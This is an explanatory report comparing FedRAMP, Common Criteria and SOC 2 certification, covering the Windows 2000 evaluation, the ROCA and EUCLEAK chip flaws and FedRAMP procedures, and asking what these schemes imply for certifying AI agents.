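# What cloud security certification teaches about certifying AI agents

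## What does a security certificate tell a buyer?

A security certificate is a formal statement by someone other than the seller that a product, service or organization meets a published security standard. Certificates are common in cloud computing, where customers rent storage, processing power or software that runs on a provider's machines. Customers will probably never see the systems that hold their data, so they need some other reason to think the data will be safe. FedRAMP, Common Criteria and SOC 2 are three established schemes for giving them that reason.

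### The buyer's problem

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud providers, keeps the locations of its data centers confidential and does not let customers tour them. Each building holds many customers' systems, so a visiting customer would have physical access to other customers' equipment. Instead, customers get a report from an outside auditor who has checked the data center's controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures, such as removing a departed employee's access within a day.

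A company that buys cloud services usually depends on work inside the provider that it has little power to inspect. Some other outsourced work can be checked without an inspection. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) gives the example of a company that pays another firm to send out its sales brochures and can compare the firm's figures with the printing and mailing costs. A health care provider that hires a firm to analyze patient outcomes has no such way to check that the firm protects patients' privacy, so it is in much the same position as a cloud buyer.

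A vendor has obvious reasons to flatter itself when a buyer asks about its security, and before SOC 2 vendors had no common criteria for an adequate answer. The US Defense Department tried relying on suppliers' own word about their cybersecurity. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found them failing to meet many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine contractors are too few to give a failure rate for the whole industry, but the department tightened its rules afterwards. Outside checking costs more than self-assessment. A later draft rule put a supplier's yearly cost at about $14,300 for assessing itself and $37,000 for outside assessment and certification, not counting the cost of the controls themselves.

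If a thousand customers each examine the same provider, the last 999 reviews mostly repeat the first. AWS has already filled in two industry-standard security questionnaires for customers to download. It also points them to two commercial assessments and recommends one as a way to stop requesting the same material every year. US government agencies had the same problem. Under FedRAMP, they have reused existing approvals hundreds of times across more than 300 cloud offerings, according to FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section I. Background*, the opening part of a 2024 memo from the White House budget office.

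The savings from sharing one examination can hide a risk. Buyers who all rely on one assessor inherit that assessor's mistakes, which one of them might have caught if each had examined the service separately. This reliance can also extend through several layers of certification. The same memo directs FedRAMP to accept some outside certifications in place of new assessments, on the ground that repeating the work slows adoption.

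### The three schemes

Common Criteria is an international program in which laboratories test technology products, such as firewalls and operating systems, against written security specifications. The program's portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 more that accept them.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has organized security assessments of the cloud services that US federal agencies use since 2011. The program is being overhauled. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened a new route, 20x, to all providers alongside the older Rev5 route, under rules that become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027.

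SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's safeguards. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced it in 2011. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), written by an auditor whose firm sells these reports, describes it as the report most online-software companies are asked for during a sale.

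### Who takes part, and who pays

Each scheme has five roles. The standard setter writes the requirements, and the vendor wants to show that it meets them. The assessor, an outside firm or laboratory, examines the evidence, and a body decides who may act as an assessor. The relying buyer reads the result and usually had no part in producing it.

| | Common Criteria | FedRAMP | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
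| Standard setter | Technical communities, one specification per type of product | FedRAMP, building on federal security standards | AICPA |
| Assessor | Testing laboratory | Independent assessment firm, then FedRAMP itself | Accounting firm |
| Who admits assessors | Accreditation and national certification bodies | FedRAMP's director | State boards that license accountants |
| Who hires the assessor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
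| What the buyer receives | A certificate and a report on the evaluation | A certification and a package of evidence | The accountant's signed report |

In each scheme, the company being examined hires its examiner. Developers contract the laboratory, as the Canadian Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* page explains. Cloud providers contract the independent assessor under FedRAMP's (2026) definitions, and service companies hire the accountant who examines them. This arrangement makes some sense because no single buyer wants to pay for an examination that its competitors can read for free, whereas the vendor profits from every sale the result brings in.

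The drawback is that the company being assessed pays the assessor, and a company that dislikes strict assessors can look for another one. Cloud providers told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the firms assessing them for FedRAMP lacked consistency. Two of the schemes add a check on the assessor. FedRAMP makes the final assessment itself, and a national body oversees each Common Criteria evaluation. In SOC 2, the accountant's report goes to the buyer without a public body ruling on it first. Other ways of paying assessors are possible, but they have drawbacks too.

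### Certification, attestation and authorization

People say "certified" of all three schemes, and as a general word it does little harm. Underneath it are three different acts.

Certification in the strict sense is a body's formal statement that something meets a published standard, as in Common Criteria. The Cyber Centre says its certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and it tells purchasers to consider other factors too, including the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

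Attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's claims about its own controls. In SOC 2, the company's management describes its system in writing and asserts that the description is fair and the controls are sound. The accountant then examines those claims and reports whether they are accurate. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that this process does not produce a certificate, unlike an audit against the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Customers find this confusing, and Pierce hears the question "Is it a certification?" on almost every first call.

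Authorization is a government official's decision to accept the risk of using a system. For years FedRAMP called its approval an "authorization", and many people inside and outside government wrongly took that to mean that someone had accepted the risk on behalf of every federal agency. According to FedRAMP, the statute defines a "FedRAMP authorization" as a certification that a service has completed FedRAMP's process. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP therefore renamed its approval "FedRAMP Certification" and left the word "authorization" to the agencies.

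A federal agency gets evidence from FedRAMP and makes its own decision. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* tells agencies to work out what they need to protect before they open a provider's package, and then to test their own settings, such as whether the right logs reach the agency's monitoring system. But under the 2024 memo, as FedRAMP reproduces it, agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate, so an official who doubts it has more to explain than one who trusts it. An agency can override the presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the package seriously deficient. If it then does further work of its own and authorizes the service, it has to record why the earlier package fell short.

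### Three kinds of claim

What a buyer may conclude also depends on what the assessor was checking.

The assessor may have checked that a product has a property. A Common Criteria certificate, for example, means that a laboratory tested one version of a product and found that it had certain security features. Because the certificate covers only that version, it can soon become outdated. On October 23, 2026, the Cyber Centre warned of vulnerabilities in NetScaler, a Citrix networking product with a certificate for version 13.1, build 37.241. It advised users to move to build 37.282 or later, but noted that the repaired version had no Common Criteria certificate, so customers who installed the fix would no longer be running certified software.

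A different claim is that an organization follows a process, such as reviewing staff access rights every quarter or repairing known flaws within a set number of days. FedRAMP's Rev5 route is closer to this kind of claim because it relies mainly on documented plans. A Type 1 SOC 2 report is similar. In it, the accountant judges whether the company has described its system fairly and whether its controls would meet the criteria if they operated as designed. Good procedures presumably make a breach less likely, but a company can follow all of them and still be breached.

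The strongest of these claims about an organization is that its controls worked over a period. For a Type 2 SOC 2 report, the accountant tests this by examining the controls in operation, and the report lists the tests and their results. FedRAMP's 20x route has a similar aim and relies mainly on measured outcomes, and under either route an assessor typically returns every year. The evidence is always about the past, however. AWS issues a SOC 2 report every six months, about six weeks after the audited period ends, so just before a new report arrives, the latest day covered by the old one is about seven and a half months ago. For the time since the audited period, AWS provides its own letter, and the buyer again has to take the vendor's word.

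To interpret any of these claims, the buyer has to know the scope, meaning the parts, versions and uses of a system that the certificate covers. In SOC 2, the vendor's management chooses the services, the length of the period, and which of five subjects the accountant will examine: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report that leaves out the product a customer is about to buy. Certification programs also tend to concentrate on attackers. Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Certification and Auditing* warns that they often neglect natural disasters, human error and malfunctions, and so may leave customers overconfident.

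Buyers can find most of these limits by reading the documents carefully, but not all buyers do. GAO examined eight cloud systems at federal agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring, the repeated checking that should follow approval, for only three. Most had a plan for it, but they did not always review the material the provider sent. Vendors can also buy a SOC 3 report, a short public version that they may post on a website as a seal. It often has too little detail for a buyer to judge the controls.

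### When a badge separates good vendors from bad

A certificate can be useful even to a buyer who never reads the report, as long as it is harder for bad vendors to get than for good ones. Economists call this signaling.

Suppose a security badge brings a software vendor $200,000 in extra sales. A careful vendor already does most of what the standard requires, so honest compliance costs it $80,000 and it gains $120,000. A careless vendor would have to spend $300,000 rebuilding its systems and would lose $100,000, so it doesn't get the badge. Buyers who know nothing about either company's security can then use the badge to tell them apart. This works whenever the badge's value lies between the two vendors' costs.

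Suppose a lenient assessor now offers the same badge for a total of $30,000 after only a look at the paperwork. The careless vendor buys one and gains $170,000. The careful vendor can save $50,000 by switching too. Both then have the badge without having changed their security, so buyers can no longer use it to tell them apart. One lenient assessor is enough to cause this, as long as buyers don't know or don't care who issued the badge. Buyers who caught on would stop paying extra for it. But a buyer whose own purchasing rules require the badge may keep asking for it, and vendors would then pay $30,000 just to be eligible to sell to that buyer.

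A strict badge can also improve security, as well as distinguish careful vendors from careless ones. If honest compliance cost the careless vendor $150,000 instead of $300,000, the vendor would comply, gain $50,000 and become more secure. The lenient assessor removes that incentive, because the vendor would gain $170,000 by using it instead. The example can't show how closely real badges follow real security, which has to be measured.

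### From cloud services to AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the accounts inbox, matches each invoice to an order in the purchasing database, decides whether the amounts agree, and instructs the bank to pay. Software that only drafted the payment for a clerk to approve would not count as an agent. The buyer of this agent has all of a cloud customer's worries, since the agent probably runs on someone else's servers. The buyer also has to worry that the agent could make a bad choice and pay a fraudulent invoice, even if every password is safe and every log is in order.

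Companies that sell AI already hold cloud certificates. In November 2026 Perplexity, an AI company, became the first to earn a Class C certification, roughly the old "moderate" level, through the full FedRAMP 20x process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). FedRAMP defines the practices behind its certifications as measures that protect information resources, which include hardware, software, data and staff. An agency can reasonably treat such a certificate as evidence of how a provider guards its systems, but it would be a stretch to infer that an agent running on those systems will pay the right invoice.

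A certificate for an AI agent's own conduct would have to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Cloud certification has always had a second purpose, enabling adoption. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page gives this as the purpose of FedRAMP, the largest public cloud certification program, and describes it as "not an oversight or enforcement body"; auditors elsewhere in government have that role. A reliable certificate can serve both purposes, because it gets good products to buyers sooner. The purposes conflict when a certificate still helps vendors win customers but no longer distinguishes careful vendors from careless ones. Could certificates give buyers of AI agents real assurance, or would they mainly speed adoption?

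## What does a Common Criteria certificate prove?

A Common Criteria certificate applies only to one version of a product, in one setup, assessed against one written list of security requirements. Its usefulness to a buyer depends on what is on the list, how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, and whether the buyer runs it in the same setup. Windows 2000, a Microsoft operating system for office computers and servers, received its certificate in October 2002. The main documents are public, and the certificate set off an unusually blunt argument about its value.

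### Windows 2000 goes through an evaluation

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs Common Criteria in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal standards institute, NIST, founded it in 1997. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) identifies the target of evaluation, the exact thing the laboratory examined, as three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, running on a listed set of Intel-type machines.

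The vendor supplies a security target, a document that states what the vendor claims for the product and the setting in which customers are expected to use it. Its functional requirements cover what the product does. Windows, for example, had to identify each user before allowing any action the security functions controlled. Its assurance requirements cover the evidence, such as design documents, test coverage and a search for vulnerabilities. The laboratory checks the product only against the security target.

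The vendor also proposes where the product's boundary lies, so awkward parts can end up outside it. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, gives the example in *SoK* of a vendor that leaves logins to the customer's central directory. The laboratory then assumes the login works and never tests it. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluators treated its network connection as always trusted. The certification report said attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the local network, so the certificate was of very little use to a customer who bought the camera for a shared office network.

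Vendors can adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, instead of writing their own. Microsoft used NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) for Windows. NSA had derived it from a class of requirements in the Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, so much of what Windows was required to do in 2002 had been set before the World Wide Web existed.

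Microsoft then paid a laboratory at SAIC, a government contractor, to evaluate Windows. SAIC's evaluators installed Windows in five configurations, including a stand-alone workstation and a server that manages logins for a network. They ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each one, ran its manual tests on a sample, and wrote tests of their own, partly to cover areas they thought Microsoft had missed. Validators from the Aerospace Corporation, acting for NIAP, sat in on meetings and reviewed test plans and drafts. NIAP published a summary and kept the proprietary part of the laboratory's report confidential.

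Windows 2000 did not meet the profile exactly as written. NSA had listed two ways for an administrator to pick out events of interest: record everything and search it later, or filter what gets recorded. Microsoft offered only the search. NIAP decided that the profile's writers had meant "either/or" but that the format gave them no way to write it. The profile also called for tests of the machine underneath the security software. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this didn't apply because the hardware was part of the target, and "after considerable discussion" NIAP agreed. Both decisions look reasonable, and NIAP published them. Still, the parties partly negotiated what counted as conformance, and the laboratory sided with the company that was paying it.

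In 2006, 22 countries belonged to the international arrangement for accepting each other's certificates. It covered evaluations up to level 4 of 7, so a vendor could sell a product in all 22 countries after one evaluation. In the United States, NSA itself had to do the extra testing for levels above 4.

### What the levels measure

The seven evaluation assurance levels are fixed packages of assurance requirements. Their official names run from "functionally tested" at level 1, through "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" at level 4, to "formally verified design and tested" at level 7, where the developer has to give mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level means more documents, more testing and a more thorough search for weaknesses. (Some proposals for AI audits have since borrowed the idea of assurance levels.)

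None of this measures how strong the product's security is. Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could build a program that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at level 4. The evaluation would be sound, but the program would be useless to this customer. A buyer therefore has to know both the level and the requirements the product was evaluated against. A low level against demanding requirements may well be worth more than a high level against easy ones.

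### Which attackers did the Windows profile assume?

NSA wrote the Controlled Access Protection Profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidents and casual attempts to break in. The profile excluded "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". It lists no threats, because NSA derived its objectives from organizational policies instead. Its listed assumptions are that administrators are competent and honest, that users cooperate, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules.

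An office that connected Windows 2000 to the internet violated the last of these assumptions as soon as someone opened a web page. Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained the profile to ordinary buyers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you completely trust its developer. He thought the certificate was good evidence that Windows met the profile's requirements, but that those requirements were inadequate.

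Shapiro's point about the assumptions is hard to dispute, since it rests on NSA's own text. He also criticized level 4, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is complete but never checks the numbers. He wrote that a level 4 evaluation "is not required to examine the software at all". That is an overstatement in this case, because SAIC installed the software and ran many tests on it. He may be closer to the truth about the source code, since the evidence that NIAP summarized includes "design details and system internals" but doesn't mention source code.

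Shapiro had a rival product of sorts, a research operating system that he expected to reach level 7. But he acknowledged that Microsoft had used the most complete standard profile then available for operating systems, and that commercial versions of Unix and Linux were no better certified. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) defended the standard by replying that people often overstate what a level shows about a product's security, which also concedes that buyers misread the certificate.

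The sellers did little to prevent the misreading. When Microsoft (2002) announced the result of its "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment", it quoted Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on protecting critical infrastructure, who called it "a great step forward". A Microsoft vice president said the evaluation covered the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system. That may have been true, since Microsoft had claimed functions beyond the profile, and Sun's Solaris had a certificate against the same profile. But testing more functions doesn't change what kind of attacker the evaluators had in mind. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, also blamed the people who write the standards. He thought they worried that vendors would see assurance as impossibly difficult, and that this had led to "grade inflation" in how they described the levels.

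### Four years later, no proof of benefit

From July 2002, US policy required evaluated products for national security systems. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) surveyed 24 federal agencies, 18 of which had bought such products. Fifteen of the 18 reported some benefit, mostly help in choosing what to buy. Ten reported trouble getting products. All ten said the versions on NIAP's list were not the latest, and seven said products they needed weren't on it.

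NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had examined. Six of seven vendors said that evaluation had improved how they develop software, which could also help products that are never evaluated. But a vendor could respond to a flaw by withdrawing the affected feature from the evaluation and still sell the feature.

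Nobody could say whether these evaluations made systems safer, because NIAP had not collected figures on flaws and fixes. This was partly because laboratories sign nondisclosure agreements with vendors. A single fix could have been worth the whole cost of an evaluation, even if two or three may seem few for months of work. The Defense Department agreed with GAO that NIAP should start collecting this data.

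Evaluation was slow and expensive. Janovsky and colleagues report that a typical evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that 10 to 18 months was common and that products could be obsolete by the end. Helmut Kurth, who ran a testing laboratory, said in the same article that testing could take as little as two to four weeks if done during development. The two were probably measuring different periods. GAO found that vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, whereas laboratories count from when the contract is signed until testing ends. Vendors needed about six months on average just to write the documents. Windows 2000 took longer than Kent's range. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, operating systems went in for evaluation around 1999 and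 the results arrived in 2002. Microsoft ended mainstream support for Windows 2000 in 2005, three years after certification.

The queue was also growing, from about 20 products in evaluation in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006. Meanwhile, NIAP had lost about ten validators in a single year, and training a new one took one to two years.

John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had a more basic objection. He told Nextgov that the criteria required a product to have certain security features but didn't require anyone to look for exploitable weaknesses in its other features, so buyers were using the process as a "procurement checklist". The president of Kurth's laboratory answered that the agencies probably weren't using the process correctly and had "to do their homework". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but GAO also wanted agencies to read the security target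 before they bought. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), even Shapiro said that the scheme itself was sound and that his complaint was about cost-effectiveness.

### From levels to narrow profiles

NIAP once planned to deal with its shrinking budget by charging fees and concentrating on medium- and high-assurance evaluations. It later did almost the opposite and dropped assurance levels. Under the current American rule, which Patel describes as "exact conformance", every product of a given type must meet the same protection profile, with nothing added or left out. Vendors may choose only among the options a profile offers.

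Each profile now comes with published test steps. In an example of Patel's, a vendor claims that its firewall supports twelve ways of encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers the firewall one method at a time, records which ones it accepts, and finds that it supports only nine. A review of the documents would miss this, because vendors often copy claims from an older product's paperwork. Two laboratories that follow the same steps should also get the same result, and a vendor can run the tests on its own product beforehand. Published steps therefore make it harder for a vendor to gain by picking a lenient laboratory.

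This approach sacrifices depth. Evaluators search public sources for known flaws, then try attacks based on what they find. They simulate an attacker with "basic" potential, meaning one with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, but national security systems attract more capable attackers. Evaluators also test settings one at a time, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact.

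Passing some of the listed tests proves more than passing others, but the certificate is the same in every case. Evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections because they control the other end. When the device has to start the connection itself, Patel sometimes had to copy testing tools onto it and improvise. Some safety features only act when hardware fails, and the evaluator may need a specially modified build to trigger them, in which case the tested software differs slightly from what customers get.

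The customer has to set the product up the way the laboratory did. The instructions are often in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and Patel writes that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. A security update can also leave the customer with an uncertified version, as the NetScaler repair did. NIAP and other national bodies let vendors extend a certificate to small changes without a full evaluation, but these bodies work more slowly than attackers.

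Much of the world still uses the levels. Common Criteria now has a basis in EU law through the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which the European Commission adopted in early 2024. The scheme is voluntary and began taking effect in February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the laboratory imitated. The EU has kept graded depth, while the United States has moved to uniform tests. Uniform tests let a buyer compare two firewalls directly but not ask for a deeper examination of one, while levels allow the deeper examination but not the direct comparison. According to Patel, EUCC's newer mechanisms still tie a certificate to a named version, and it is an open question whether the two approaches will converge or become separate regional systems.

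### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Laboratories look hardest at the security chips inside bank cards, passports and login tokens. If deep evaluation reliably finds serious flaws, it should find them there. Two flaws in chips made by Infineon, a large German manufacturer, cast doubt on that reliability.

In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's software created keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software chose primes with a recognizable structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to try. An attacker needed only the public half of the key to recover the primes, and could then sign documents as the card's owner. Ansper (2017) estimated that the attack would take about 140 processor-years for a 2,048-bit key, or about seven weeks on a thousand processors.

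The flaw had been present in devices certified above level 5 since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the research group that found it. It therefore survived for at least five years. There seems to be no published count of the evaluations it passed through, but Janovsky and colleagues linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 others that referred to those 16. CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for EU institutions, reported that Estonia decided to update 760,000 national ID cards.

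*EUCLEAK*, by Thomas Roche, describes a flaw that lasted longer, in the Infineon chip most common in the small USB tokens that people use to log in. One step in the chip's signature calculation took a slightly different time depending on a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step, Roche could work out the secret key, which an attacker can use to clone the token. According to the paper's estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's security blog (Schneier, 2024), the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and went undetected in about 80 evaluations and nearly 30 reviews of updates to certified products. These evaluations used the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory is supposed to imitate a skilled and well-equipped attacker.

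If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95 to the power of 80, or less than 2%. So either the chance of catching it was well below 5% or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both. Janovsky and colleagues write that the same laboratory usually does a product's later re-evaluations, and that its methods and results are often confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the work. A buyer could reasonably have been reassured by the many certificates for chips with this software, but they were much weaker evidence of security than they seemed.

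Defenders of smart-card evaluation can reply that its purpose is to make attacks difficult, and that it has done so. The EUCLEAK attack requires physical access to the token and costly equipment, according to AttackerKB's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024). Roche had earlier helped to break a Google security key that used another company's chip. According to Janovsky and colleagues, that team found a direct attack on a protected commercial chip so hard that they first practiced on a related card that gave them more control. Roche did the same for EUCLEAK. Someone who steals a token and has only a few hours is unlikely to manage such an attack. The industry also responded once it knew of the flaw. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, credits Infineon with patching quickly, and according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some German-certified products apparently had to be recertified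 with corrected software.

This reply is fairly convincing for physical attacks, but less so for ROCA, which an attacker could exploit without touching the card. It also doesn't hold for every evaluated product. Patel recalls a PIN-entry terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. Nobody has compared certified chips with similar uncertified ones, so it is hard to say how much of the protection Infineon and its competitors would have built without the evaluations.

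### How often do certified products turn out to be vulnerable?

Janovsky and colleagues built a program, sec-certs, that downloads the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate and matches the product names against the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them, about 7%.

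The true share is certainly higher. The program could match only 684 certificates to any product record in the database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. That rate is probably too high for certified products in general, because products tend to get a record when someone reports a flaw in them. About one in nine matches was also wrong. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the boundary that the laboratory examined. The researchers defend this choice by saying that most buyers expect the whole product to be covered.

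Of the vulnerabilities found, 59% became public after the product received its certificate. A laboratory can't look up a flaw that nobody has reported, so this figure mostly shows the limits of a search based on known flaws. The other 41% were already public on the certification date. Some vendors may have fixed them in the certified version, but the documents often don't record this. The most common types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software, with buffer overflows at the top.

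Among products other than smart cards, Janovsky and colleagues found almost no correlation between certification level and the number of vulnerabilities (–0.02, where –1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer). They left out smart cards because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. Higher levels correlated modestly with lower average severity (–0.28). The grade of vulnerability analysis had slightly stronger correlations, at –0.08 for number and –0.34 for average severity.

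This is some evidence, though not proof, that deeper evaluation helps keep out the worst flaws. Vendors choose their level, and those that pay for a high one may already be more careful or may sell simpler products. A certified product may also have many known flaws just because it is popular and many researchers have examined it.

The researchers also read 25 official updates to certified products in which vulnerabilities had been found. One vendor left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the certificate was issued. Several declared the flaw outside the scope of the evaluation and gave their reasons in a document that isn't public. Certificates also don't seem to end early because of vulnerabilities. Of 43 that lasted less than a year,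 only two were for products with a known flaw.

The public documents did help trace a flaw once someone had found it. In June 2017, an Austrian company affected by ROCA sent a warning to EU governments. It named two products from a firm that built on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon itself. Estonia didn't realize the warning applied to its own cards and learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later showed that an expert could have traced the shared software from the certificates in the warning to the Estonian cards, though an automatic search alone would have missed the link.

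### Common Criteria in the cloud

Common Criteria reached the cloud mainly through components, typically hardware security modules, which store encryption keys, and hypervisors, which divide one physical machine among several customers. These have version numbers and a boundary that a vendor can describe, so a laboratory can test them much as it would test a firewall. Even a dedicated module can inherit a flaw from the chip inside it. EUCLEAK, for example, affected the YubiHSM 2, a small security module, as well as login tokens.

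The scheme is poorly suited to whole cloud services. A provider may change its software every week or every day, but an evaluation takes months, so the provider would replace the evaluated version long before the certificate was issued. Customers also can't set up the software in the certified way themselves, because the provider runs the only copy. Patel discusses certifying the process that produces the software, or a small core that rarely changes, and finds that neither idea is ready for use.

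Even some of the component tests stop working in the cloud. Encryption keys need random numbers, and evaluators have to identify the physical source of the randomness. A company that rents a virtual machine can't tell them, because the hardware belongs to someone else. A cloud provider can truthfully say that its customers' keys are in a certified module, while its staff's access rights, its control panel and most of its software have never had a Common Criteria evaluation.

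## How does FedRAMP work, and did it speed cloud adoption?

FedRAMP covers a whole running cloud service rather than single components. The US government set it up after telling its agencies to move to the cloud. In December 2010, the White House budget office began requiring agencies to use cloud services wherever feasible, under a policy called "Cloud First". Two months later, it told them to consider secure cloud options before any new investment in computing. Each agency was legally responsible for the security of its data on a contractor's machines, so without FedRAMP, agencies would have had to repeat one another's reviews.

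The budget office created FedRAMP in December 2011 to avoid this repetition. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program and describes it as "do once, use many times". According to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), agencies had until June 2014 to put their cloud services through FedRAMP. The only exception was private clouds that served a single organization from inside federal buildings.

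### The traditional route

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the traditional route, the basis of today's Rev5 process. The first step is to assign the service an impact level based on the harm that a leak, a corrupted file or an outage could do to an agency. The level is low if the damage would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems are usually at the high level. About three-quarters of authorizations in April 2023 were at the moderate level. In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced the three levels with classes A to D.

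The level determines the baseline, which is the minimum set of controls the service needs. FedRAMP's baselines draw on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls. The provider writes a system security plan explaining how it meets, or plans to meet, each control. It then hires an assessor, who writes a test plan, runs the tests and reports the results. Finally, the provider lists the weaknesses it hasn't fixed, with a date for fixing each one.

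A service can therefore pass with known weaknesses. The first agency to take on the service is called the sponsor. An official there reads the whole package, asks for changes and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's central office reviews the test plan and the assessor's report only after the sponsor has made this commitment. It can still ask for more fixes before it lists the service as approved.

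Instead of finding a sponsor, providers could once apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The board chose services partly by how widely agencies already used them. Agency officials told GAO in 2019 that the board took longer than agencies did but seemed to review packages in more detail. By October 2024 the board had been shut for nearly a year, according to FedRAMP (2025).

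After approval, the provider uploads an update every month, including its progress on the list of weaknesses. The rules that GAO examined in 2019 also required retesting 97 core controls at least once a year. The monthly updates were of limited use to agencies because they came as copy-protected PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, which agencies couldn't feed into their own security software. The government's document portal alerted an agency to new uploads only if someone there had selected "Watch this Page", an option agencies didn't know existed. Of the 23 agencies that answered, 21 wanted better monitoring. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO has again told three agencies, including the State Department, to carry out continuous monitoring in full.

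### One control, from requirement to evidence

Suppose the baseline requires a provider to remove a departed employee's access within a day. The provider first fills in a summary that divides responsibility for every control between itself and the agency. They share responsibility for this one, because the provider must remove access for its own engineers and the agency must do so for its own staff's accounts on the service. The provider then explains in its security plan how it does its part. For example, its personnel system might send a notice that switches off the account automatically.

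The assessor then has to find out whether this happens. For each of the 40 people who left in the past year, the assessor could compare the leaving date with the time the account closed. If three accounts stayed open for a week, the assessor records the failure and the provider adds it to the list of weaknesses. Under the budget office's rules for such lists, the entry should describe the weakness, name the office responsible, estimate the cost, identify the source of the money, and give milestones and a completion date. The agency's official reads the entry and decides whether the agency can accept the weakness until that date.

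The agency has to do the same for its own staff's accounts, with its own plan, tests and list of repairs. GAO's 2019 report checked how well four agencies did this for ten systems, using a sample of 24 core controls. Nine of the ten security plans didn't fully describe how the agency had put its controls in place. Only three assessment reports summarized the test results for all the selected controls. GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. For half of the systems, the agency had no letter authorizing the cloud service, and only three such letters had reached FedRAMP's central office. Without the letter, the office may be slow to warn an agency that its provider has had a security incident.

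Gaps in documents don't prove that the controls were missing. Agencies explained that they were tracking every repair but had left some out of the plan they showed GAO, or that they couldn't write down a provider's confidential information. The Environmental Protection Agency generally disagreed with GAO's recommendations, and GAO withdrew one of the report's recommendations after receiving new information. The sample was too small to represent the whole government. Still, an official who signs without seeing the test results is relying only on a description of the control.

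### The presumption of adequacy

Reusing a security package saves little if every agency distrusts the previous agency's work. Officials told GAO in 2019 that the quality of packages varied, and that inconsistencies had forced some agencies to do additional work. A security officer also has a personal reason to repeat a review, since they will probably be blamed more for a breach than credited for a fast approval.

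The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 created the presumption of adequacy that the 2024 memo repeats. *FedRAMP Codified* (2023), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as a presumption about the service's security measures. The statute is slightly narrower, applying the presumption to the assessment and the materials in the package. An agency must therefore presume that the evidence is good enough to use, but that evidence can still reveal a risk that the particular agency shouldn't take.

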